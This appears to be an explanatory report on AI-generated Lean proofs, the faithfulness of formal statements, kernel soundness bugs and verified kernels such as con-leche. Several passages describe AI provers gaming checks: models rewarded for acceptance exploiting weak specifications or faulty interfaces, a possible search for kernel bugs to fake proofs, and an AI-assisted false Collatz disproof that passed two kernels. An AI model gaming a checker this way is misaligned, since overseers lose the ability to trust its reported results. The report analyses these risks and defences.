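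A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with an informal one easily, but the work becomes laborious when the statement relies on definitions that nobody has checked. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of it. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the regular families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully.

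He considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Suppose the definition of one sporadic group were wrong and described some other group. The real one would then be missing from the list, "every finite simple group is on this list" would be false, and no proof could exist. The argument is weaker if a faulty definition only added groups that don't belong, because "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true. Proving the theorem would rule out that error only if the theorem also stated that everything on the list is a finite simple group and that no group appears twice.

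### Checking a theorem and checking a paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and a model has to turn an informal argument into any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the model has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments, without changing what they mean. Success at the first task, which is easier, shows that the theorem is true but not that the informal argument is correct.

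They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model instead found the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the Lean file as a check on the written argument would have accepted a faulty argument.

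When the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a model that finds a broken step does best by replacing it, as this model did.

Their main case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which answers one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that some 10,000 software agents produced the proof's 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean in 88 hours. No human had read all of it when Gamburd wrote. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

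Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code and found at least two differences. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorems need derivatives up to order m + 5. The paper's argument sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid, which is just fast enough for the sum to converge. The Lean version uses the fourth power, and this faster decay requires one more derivative.

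The other difference is in a bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound uses a single measure of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean bound also involves that difference's gradient and comes from another chain of inequalities. The paper cites a textbook theorem at this step. The Lean proof uses a less direct argument that needs only an easier fact, presumably because that fact was simpler to formalise.

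They conclude from this that the Lean code does not show that the paper's proof is correct. They don't claim that the proof is wrong, and they grant that the code establishes the theorem. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code's description, equates the formal theorems with two of the outcomes listed in the Clay institute's official prize problem, published in 2000. The extra derivative evidently did not prevent the Lean proof from being completed.

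The paper's title is therefore right that Lean verification "does not guarantee" a correct written proof, but the suggestion that it may offer no confidence at all goes too far. Many proofs are wrong because the theorem is false, and the Lean code rules that out. It doesn't establish that each lemma holds as printed. A system that trains on the Lean proofs therefore learns nothing false from a mismatch with the written proof, but one that trains on the 166 written pages because "the proof is checked in Lean" may learn a lemma that nobody has checked.

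Gamburd's own complaint would apply even if the paper and the code matched exactly. He argues that a proof traditionally both certified a theorem and showed other people why it was true, and that OpenAI provided only the certification. He wants nothing to count as mathematics until a human has understood it. That is a view about the purpose of mathematics, and it gives no reason to think that a certified theorem might be false.

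### Harder than any computational problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation in general, which they sum up by saying that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with a simple-looking passage in an imaginary textbook. The writer takes a polynomial equation, defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(n + 1). The writer then remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

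The remark is trivial if n exists. But the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r does not exist. A translator should refuse to translate the passage, but could carelessly write it in Lean with a standard function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

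No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether n exists, if equations with nine or more unknowns are allowed. This holds even if the algorithm can use an imaginary oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether any given program ever stops. The oracle can determine whether the equation for a given n has a solution, so the algorithm could test n = 0, then n = 1 and so on. This search finds a suitable n if there is one, but otherwise never ends. The oracle cannot detect that the search will never end, because it only works on ordinary programs and the search itself uses the oracle.

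Stronger oracles fail in the same way on more elaborate definitions, which alternate "there is a number such that" with "for every number". The exact meaning of "harder than any computational problem" is that for any fixed level of this hierarchy, some passages lie above it.

The theorem is about a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. A practical translator can instead report that it can't decide and ask the author. It can also require help, which is how program verification deals with the limits set by Rice's theorem. Lean's library has another version of "the smallest number such that", which requires a proof that such a number exists. With that version, the passage about x + y = n does not compile. A translator could instead make the condition explicit by saying that *if* n exists, then the equation for r holds.

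Whether the passage is ambiguous is also debatable. Its meaning is clear enough, though perhaps nobody knows whether it describes anything. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which proposes translating language models' output into formal structures, accepts the theorem as a limit on such methods. Its design allows a truly ambiguous sentence to keep several candidate translations, with a stated policy for handling them.

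A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often translators fail on the sentences people write. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code, the altered hypothesis in Causal Smith and the zeros in Buzzard's example had nothing to do with undecidable equations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* makes a better practical argument about the usual procedure, in which a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it. That procedure would let mistranslations through even if every question about existence were easy to answer.

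### The Connes dispute

In August 2026, people disagreed about whether a large Lean development was about the right objects. Connes's rigidity conjecture stated that a group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetry) with two technical properties is determined by a certain algebra built from it (MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). OpenAI disproved the conjecture by constructing different groups with the same algebra.

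A paper by Nielsen called this disproof invalid. According to its abstract, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of published Lean code and found "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also formalised both obstructions in Lean, with no gaps, and concluded that the conjecture remains open.

Lean accepted both OpenAI's development and Nielsen's objection to it. If Lean is sound, the two sets of theorems can't contradict each other, and if they seem to, they must be about different formal objects. The dispute is then over whose definitions describe the groups in question, and running the kernel again on either file won't settle that. A stricter test would be for Nielsen, or anyone else, to try to prove the obstructions for the groups defined in OpenAI's code. Success would produce a proof of a contradiction in Lean, while failure would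 suggest that the obstructions apply to something else.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed two explicit groups that also refute the conjecture. Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture remains open therefore no longer holds, even if the objection to OpenAI's counterexample is right. Zhou had help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's basic pair of groups differ because only one contains elements of order four, meaning elements that return to the starting point after exactly four repetitions. Zhou's two groups consist of the same parts, joined in different ways. Zhou used Lean only for selected steps and checked the whole argument personally.

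### Testing the statement before trusting the proof

People can test a specification much as they test a program, and some of the tests are proofs. The easiest is to prove something that should follow from the specification. Anyone who tried to prove that [2, 5, 9] is a legal input for the search program would fail at once, because the proof would require 2 to be less than 2. Anyone who put small numbers into Buzzard's line would see the zeros immediately. People can test a new mathematical definition by proving known theorems about it, and Axiom's classification proof is in effect a very large test of this kind.

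One can also test a program specification by checking which known good and bad programs it accepts. The table shows the results for five attempts to specify sorting. "Rejects" means that the program breaks the specification on at least one list.

| Specification of the result | Correct sort | Always returns the empty list | Replaces every item with 0 | Sorts but drops duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
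| In order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, same length as the input | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| In order, same distinct items | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| In order, same items the same number of times | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Strictly increasing, same items the same number of times | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The bad programs expose the three specifications that are too weak, and the good program shows that the last one is too strict, because [2, 2] cannot be put in strictly increasing order. No single bad program exposes all three weak specifications. The one that writes zeros satisfies the second, the one that drops duplicates satisfies the third, and the one that returns the empty list satisfies only the first. Like any test suite, the collection can miss a case nobody thought of. But people can put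 far more effort into a specification than into a single output, because it may be used to judge thousands of programs. Such tests matter most when a system writes its own specifications, as Wilf and colleagues' proposer does.

Another common check is back-translation, in which a model translates the formal statement into plain language and somebody compares the result with the original claim. Causal Smith does this for each statement. It stores each result as a network that records which definitions and lemmas every claim uses, and if a statement changes, it reopens the ones that depend on it. Tan and Syrgkanis point out that new theorems have no trusted human version, so models have written both sides of the comparison. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may be unfaithful, and that if the aim is to validate a written proof, somebody must still compare the two arguments.

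Models have a mixed record as judges of faithfulness. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined a book for which Meta claimed 56% of the target statements and could not find a single accurate one. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the successes in the algebraic geometry text, about 60% of the book, were exactly the things already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. These reports cover individual books, not a random sample, but if McCarthy is right, the checking was close to worthless for the book he examined.

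On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra helped to document both Navier–Stokes mismatches, locating each in a little over three minutes in code that nobody had read in full. Bastounis and colleagues had told the model which passage they suspected was mistranslated, so the result doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a fault without that prompt. It does suggest that models are more useful for pointing out suspect lines than for approving translations. A person can confirm a reported mismatch by reading two short passages, but an approval gives them nothing specific to check.

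For a sharper comparison, two people or two different models can formalise the statement independently, and a prover then tries to show that the versions are equivalent. If one version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zeros and the other doesn't, the attempt fails, and the counterexample shows where they differ. Lean checks the equivalence, so this stage involves no judge of faithfulness. However, the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, just as one verifier asked in three ways tends to miss the same errors.

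Human review remains the usual final check, but it is also fallible. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, an audit of five commonly used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous theorems, statements with counterexamples and unreliable axioms. These findings show that widely used statements can stay wrong for some time, though their number is not an error rate.

### Short, reused and written by somebody else

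The objection is weakest when the specification is short. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean proof of a theorem that can be stated in one sentence: for every C > 0 and every N, there are a number n ≥ N and a set of n points in the plane with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart. A mathematician can compare this with Erdős's conjecture in a few minutes without reading any of the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, but readers can check whether it proves the right theorem by reading one line, which is much like Buzzard's but excludes the zeros.

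Reusing a definition gives people more chances to find mistakes in it. If Mathlib's definition of a prime number were wrong, standard theorems about primes would fail, and people would notice. The problems in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* benefit from this because they rely mostly on definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additions. Reviewers check each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and a program called Comparator then checks that a submitted proof proves the stated theorem. Rute recommends putting the theorem statement in a separate "challenge file" even for people who don't use Comparator, because this fixes the statement before anyone starts to prove it.

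That separation stops a prover from weakening the statement until it is easy to prove. The Clay institute set the terms of the Navier–Stokes problem a quarter of a century before OpenAI's agents began work, so the agents could not choose a more convenient question. The agents did write the Lean version of the problem, and somebody has to compare it with the official text, but that takes far less reading than 616,000 lines.

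The rest of the objection then concerns a few details a reader can look up, such as whether ℕ includes 0 and what a function returns for an empty set. People must also judge whether the theorem or program is the one they need, which no formal comparison can settle. They make these judgements once for each specification, whereas a trained judge has to make one for every output.

Few specifications are this convenient. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, that needed more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked the necessary concepts. Self-play also removes the protection of an outside author, since the system poses its own problems. That does little harm while the system learns only to prove formal statements, because a proof of an odd or trivial statement is still correct. The risk returns when the system also attaches ordinary-language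 descriptions to its theorems and learns from them.

A growing library calls for similar care, mainly over its definitions. A new lemma, once proved, cannot change the meaning of anything already in the library. But if a new definition is wrong, every later theorem that uses it can be formally valid and still have a meaning nobody intended. People who cannot read everything a system produces should therefore read its definitions and main statements first. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means about 5,600 lines out of more than 250,000, which would take one careful reader 56 hours at 100 lines an hour.

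## Whether the checker can be trusted against a strong prover

A careful reader of those 5,600 lines can confirm that a theorem states the right thing, but Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the theorem is true if the checker also accepts false proofs. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for many years users found very few soundness faults in Lean. That record came mostly from people who wanted their proofs to be valid, and a self-improving system tests the same software much harder.

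A strong prover makes far more attempts than a person does. Suppose one attempt in ten million triggers a fault in the checker. A person who writes 20 proofs a day would trigger it about once in 1,400 years. Dong and Ma's system generated 241 million proofs, so it would have triggered the fault about 24 times.

The reward then makes exploiting a bug in the checker more common. A mathematician who finds that Lean accepts a proof of 1 = 2 reports a bug, but a training loop rewards the proof, which makes the next model more likely to write others like it. If each round of training made such proofs ten times as common, they would go from one attempt in ten million to nearly every attempt within seven rounds. A strong prover may not need to find bugs by luck, because it can read the checker's source code and search for them.

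In December 2025, Rute wrote on the Lean community's forum that the most sophisticated way for an AI system to fake a proof is to exploit a true soundness bug. Two months later, another post there predicted that models might eventually learn to fake Lean proofs, especially if they trained by reinforcement learning on direct feedback from the proof assistant.

A trained judge often misses only certain kinds of error. It may overlook sign errors, for example, but still notice a missing case. A contradiction in a proof checker is worse, because every statement follows from it. One fault can therefore raise β, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, from zero to one. The operator can easily test for such a fault by mixing a few known falsehoods, such as 1 = 2, into the problems and stopping the run if the checker accepts one.

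### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no missing steps, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault.

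*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that two unrelated programming errors let the false proof through. The official kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but had a gap elsewhere, and the false proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura stresses that the error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's underlying theory.

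Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report, but the false proof had already been public for three days when the report came in. Wilf and colleagues' main training run took only about 24 hours, so a loop that relied on the faulty kernel could have finished three such runs before the report.

It isn't clear how the proof came to exploit the faults in both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, publishing the fault in one checker helped the model get a false proof past both. Breitner hypothesized that models had simply become strong enough to find such errors.

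Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped to search the Lean kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search found other programming mistakes, which Lean's developers fixed in six changes. Nanoda caught all of these mistakes. Neither they nor the original fault could affect someone writing proofs in the ordinary way, because triggering them required special code that passed material straight to the kernel. Years of honest use would therefore not have exposed these faults, and such use is little evidence of how many others remain.

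Some people suggested restricting the feature that allows such code. De Moura replied that an attacker could get around the earlier stages of Lean anyway, and that the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

Other kinds of proof system have had similar problems. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (July 2026) reported that their AI auditor had found a serious soundness fault in a library for OpenVM, a system that produces short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly.

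### Isolated rechecking and independent kernels

A Lean proof can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. In principle, these programs could change Lean's files or memory, and a message that the build succeeded would then be no evidence that the proof is valid. Comparator, the tool that matches a submitted proof to a trusted statement, therefore builds submissions in a sandbox. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which the kernel reads outside the sandbox, where the submitter's programs do not run. According to the instructions on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the operator also gives Comparator a list of permitted axioms.

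Since October 2026, Lean has also included a single command that exports a whole development and rechecks it in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter setting that runs four more kernels. This setting adds a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, which might make the ordinary version silently give a wrong answer.

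More kernels help only if their faults differ. A false proof has to get past all of them, which makes the attacker's search harder, but the Collatz disproof got past two. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third kernel, would not have helped, because its code for that kind of definition was ported from the official kernel and had the same fault. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, but they amount to far fewer than 36 independent checks if some of them copy each other's code or their developers misunderstood the same rule.

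### A kernel with a proof of its own

Comparing kernels exposes faults one at a time, whereas a proof that a kernel is sound would rule out all its programming errors at once. Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but in the summer of 2026 it did not yet cover the kind of definition at fault. Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, looked for a faster way.

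On July 30 he asked Anthropic's model Claude to write a kernel that justified every step it took. When it simplified an expression, for example, it would also prove in a simple system of set theory that the old and new expressions meant the same thing. This applies the method of certifying algorithms to the checker itself. The kernel handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. For the compiler step that Namjoshi and Zuck studied, a certificate for each run took far less work than a proof about the program. But a kernel takes an enormous number of tiny steps, and justifying each one took too long.

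So Breitner went back to the other method, a single proof that covers every input. The result is con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean began shipping with con-leche in October, about eleven weeks after the first attempt.

The proof shows that every development con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A development is all the definitions, axioms and theorems con-leche is given. A model interprets each type in the development as a set, and each object of that type as a member of the set. For example, the type of natural numbers becomes the set {0, 1, 2, …}, and the expression 2 + 2 becomes its member 4.

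Lean treats statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. In the model, a true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5 becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, that proof would have to become a member of the empty set, which has none. Con-leche therefore cannot accept such a proof, no matter how long a system searches for one.

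This covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as errors in the program, but it relies on several assumptions, including that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes translations in both directions between a type theory like Lean's and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Translating the type theory into sets requires the extra assumption that there are inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes of sets whose existence ZFC does not prove. The con-leche proof has to assume consistency because no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

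The argument is also circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and con-leche is supposed to catch errors in the official kernel. In principle, a fault in the official kernel could have made it accept a bad proof about con-leche. This risk seems much smaller than the risk of using the official kernel alone in a training loop, because the kernel had to be right about one development, written under human supervision, instead of millions of submissions from a system rewarded for any acceptance. Anyone can also recheck the con-leche proof with nanoda or another kernel.

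The proof covers con-leche's code as Lean defines it, but a computer runs a compiled version. If Lean's compiler or runtime (the support software that runs alongside the program) has a fault, the compiled kernel might accept something the code should reject. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. A false proof that gets past both would probably need similar faults in two unrelated compilers or runtimes, which de Moura considers very unlikely. However, con-ron inherits its guarantee from con-leche, so a mistake in the definition of "consistent" would affect both.

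Verification hasn't made checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight parallel threads. Hales puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, so each takes less than three milliseconds of computing time on average. A training loop could easily run a check that short on every proof it accepts.

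### Smaller logics, or proofs that others can recheck

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days after Gopinathan's report, he argues that Lean's kernel contains too much and that Lean should not store whole proofs.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which define objects by listing the ways to build them. For example, a natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. Definitions can also be nested, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The faulty code in July dealt with these nested definitions. Set theory and simple type theory, the logic behind the proof assistant HOL Light, start from a few basic principles, and people construct everything else from them. Paulson compares this work to breaking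 rocks, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the construction like any other proof.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the two designs from which the dispute about storage arose. In the older one, LCF, only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem. Tactics can combine these functions in any way but cannot bypass them, so the system can discard each step once it is done. Lean instead stores the complete proof that its kernel checks.

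Paulson considers the stored proofs a useless burden. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed, and nanoda missed this one too. He compares keeping the proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

De Moura argues that stored proofs separate the checker from whatever produced the proof. A kernel can read the stored proof in its own process, possibly on another computer, after the program that found it has stopped. This separation matters a good deal if an untrusted model wrote the proof and its code runs during the proof. In an LCF system, by contrast, the theorem exists inside a running program, and its safety depends on the programming language keeping the model's code away from the trusted functions.

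The follow-up search found further mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them, which soon weakened Paulson's point about independent checkers. These were programming errors found by people looking for them, not false theorems in circulation, so they are not quite the case Paulson had asked for. Nanoda's results still suggest that an up-to-date second kernel is worth running.

Paulson's preference for smaller logics looks stronger. While building the first, slow checker, Breitner produced a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves the rules that come with them. In effect, the tool does for Lean some of the work that Paulson recommends. Another developer, Arthur Adjedj, is now working on simpler kernels for Lean. Paulson would send anyone mainly concerned with soundness to HOL Light, the related HOL4, or Candle, a verified version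 of HOL Light. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) gives this choice some support, noting that HOL Light has survived particularly intense audits and that language models already write proofs for it.

A small logic can also be combined with stored proofs, which are especially useful for a self-improving system. If someone finds a fault in the kernel after a year of training, the operator can recheck every stored proof with the corrected kernel and find exactly which examples were bad. Users of an LCF system can rerun the original proof scripts, but this repeats the tactics' searches and executes the model's code again. In either case, the model has already learned from the bad examples and may need retraining.

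Paulson is right that the storage is a burden. De Moura admits that the present method for external kernels does not scale to the largest developments. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. Even building the proof, before exporting it, may require a large computer. Buzzard reports on Xena that his machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

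### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though no one could have read the library in that time.

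They worked through four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release, which were whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The first was the easy one, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had vetted it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is ½, unless s is a negative even integer or s = 1. (The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value there.) The communities put this statement in a file that used only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

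Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks, using Anthropic's Claude Code. The table shows the state of the kernel checks on the evening of the release and is taken from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Kernel | Written in | Proof of its soundness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | none | accepted all 175,187 modules; check of the exported file still running |
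| nanoda | Rust | none | accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | unfinished | accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on steps |
| con-leche, newest version | Lean | complete | accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Lean and Rust | complete | declined |

The versions in the last row declined the proof because they did not yet support one type it used, not because they found an error. By the next day, the official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the exported file. A training loop that required approval from every kernel as shipped would have discarded a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis because of this gap in completeness.

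The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. A false proof in that form would have had to get past several kernels, including verified ones, which is much stronger evidence than nanoda and the official kernel gave in July. The exercise also relied heavily on people, who isolated the statement, noticed why two kernels had not accepted the proof, and supplied the large computers. An automatic loop would need fixed rules for these tasks.

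These precautions were taken even though Breitner, writing on December 3, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts that made the agent look sneaky.

That is more reassuring about current agents than about training loops. In Tan's experiment, a model rewarded for acceptance learned to exploit weak specifications, and the interface between Kripner and Straka's prover and Lean let some invalid proofs through. Both are probably easier to exploit than a kernel. As operators write better specifications and repair their interfaces, exploiting a fault in the kernel may become the easiest way left to earn a reward for a problem the model can't solve.

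### What still has to be trusted

Even when verified kernels have checked a proof in isolation, trusting the result requires trusting the axioms, the compiler and runtime, the hardware, the software around the kernels, and the file of statements to be proved.

The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so anyone who accepts ordinary Lean proofs already accepts its assumptions. An extra axiom can easily undermine a proof that otherwise looks normal. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed the usual signs of success. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick relied on a mismatch between a standard function's logical definition and its compiled version.

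The false proof used a Lean option that lets compiled code do a calculation and takes the result as an axiom, which means the compiler must be trusted too. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms showed the additional one, so a loop that only looked for a successful build would have accepted the false proof, while one that also compared the axioms with a permitted list would have rejected it. Alpöge's library was built with Lean 4.33.1, one of the affected versions, but its list of axioms shows that the proof did not use this option.

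Hardware errors are less of a concern for a famous theorem than for a training example. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann library and obtained the same exported file, so a random memory error is very unlikely to explain why the checker accepted it. A training loop would usually check a proof once, on one machine, though it could recheck a random sample elsewhere with little extra compute. The Lean manual says the sandbox and Comparator's own code must also be trusted, since a fault in either could let a submission interfere with the check or be matched to the wrong statement.

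The file of statements is the part that grows as a project tries to prove more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for how the processor executes its instructions. Because the proofs are about the machine code itself, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The kernel checks the proofs, but people have to make sure that the specifications and rules describe the right security properties and the real processor.

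## Mathematics and software: what can be proved now and what it costs

AI agents could attempt the Signal proofs because a program, like a theorem, is already a formal object. Its text follows exact rules, and the processor's designers have specified what every instruction does. Both mathematics and software have libraries of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. A checker accepts or rejects a proof without a human grader, so a system can run the check millions of times. Leo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for checking code, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, and mathematicians adopted it later.

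Much existing software is less ready for proof than this suggests. Before anyone can verify a program, someone has to write a formal semantics for its language, a mathematically precise account of what each expression means. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is rare: such tools are missing, verification costs a lot even with them, and people may not adopt the verified code.

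### The size of formal mathematics

The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, shows how long formal proof used to take. After four years, referees of Thomas Hales's proof would say only that they were "99% certain" it was right. Hales then led a formal verification that took about a decade. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote 616,000 lines of Lean about the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours.

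That is small by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines and its proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 17 million. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The theorem is about the permanent of a square table of numbers, which for two rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs only in its signs, and fast methods exist for computing it for large tables. The theorem shows that the permanent has no such fast method using only additions and multiplications, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

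The length of a Lean proof depends heavily on what the library already contains. OpenAI's solution of Erdős's unit-distance problem, which cites a deep theorem that the library lacked, took about 67,000 lines of Lean for every page of prose. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 3,700 lines a page. Later proofs can reuse what earlier ones added, so the first theorem in a new area requires work that later ones don't have to repeat.

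Size also limits who can repeat the check. Kevin Buzzard could compile the Fermat proof only on the machine that Anthropic lent him. Compiling a Lean library means running all its tactics and checking the proofs they produce, while a kernel that reads an exported proof only has to check it. Con-leche checked the export of the larger Riemann library in only a few minutes. A self-improving system that stores its proofs in exported form can therefore recheck them fairly quickly, but it still has to recompile the parts of the library it changes.

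### One wrong number

A Lean proof fails if any essential part of it is wrong. Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn this into a simple formula. Suppose a proof contains k essential numbers, and the model writes each one correctly with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model writes the whole proof correctly in one attempt is at most

pᵏ.

The same reasoning applies to essential steps of any kind. The table shows how quickly the chance falls.

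| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |

Zhou and Li tested the formula by corrupting numbers in 2,617 correct proofs. The pass rate followed the power law, except where the altered number did not matter to the proof. They also trained a small, 135-million-parameter model to write whole proofs. It predicted 96% of the tokens correctly on held-out examples but produced no valid proofs for 218 test problems. Token accuracy is a poor guide to proof validity here, presumably because most tokens in a proof are routine and the model rarely gets those wrong.

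Zhou and Li's system, SCOPE, does the arithmetic outside the model. For example, one way to prove that 2x² + 8x + 12 is never negative is to subtract 2(x + 2)², which leaves a remainder of 4. The model only chooses the next operation and its inputs from a fixed list. A separate program calculates the remainder exactly, and another writes the Lean text. The same small model proved 117 of the 218 problems this way when it chose each step using the remainder from one step earlier. When Zhou and Li gave it the current remainder instead, it proved 191.

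DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a specialised model about fifty times as large, proved 18 and took 37.5 times as long. The comparison favours SCOPE because the test problems came from three families that its list of operations was built to handle, and because the larger model had no program to do its arithmetic. The comparison supports the formula more than it supports SCOPE as a general prover.

### Checking a proof piece by piece

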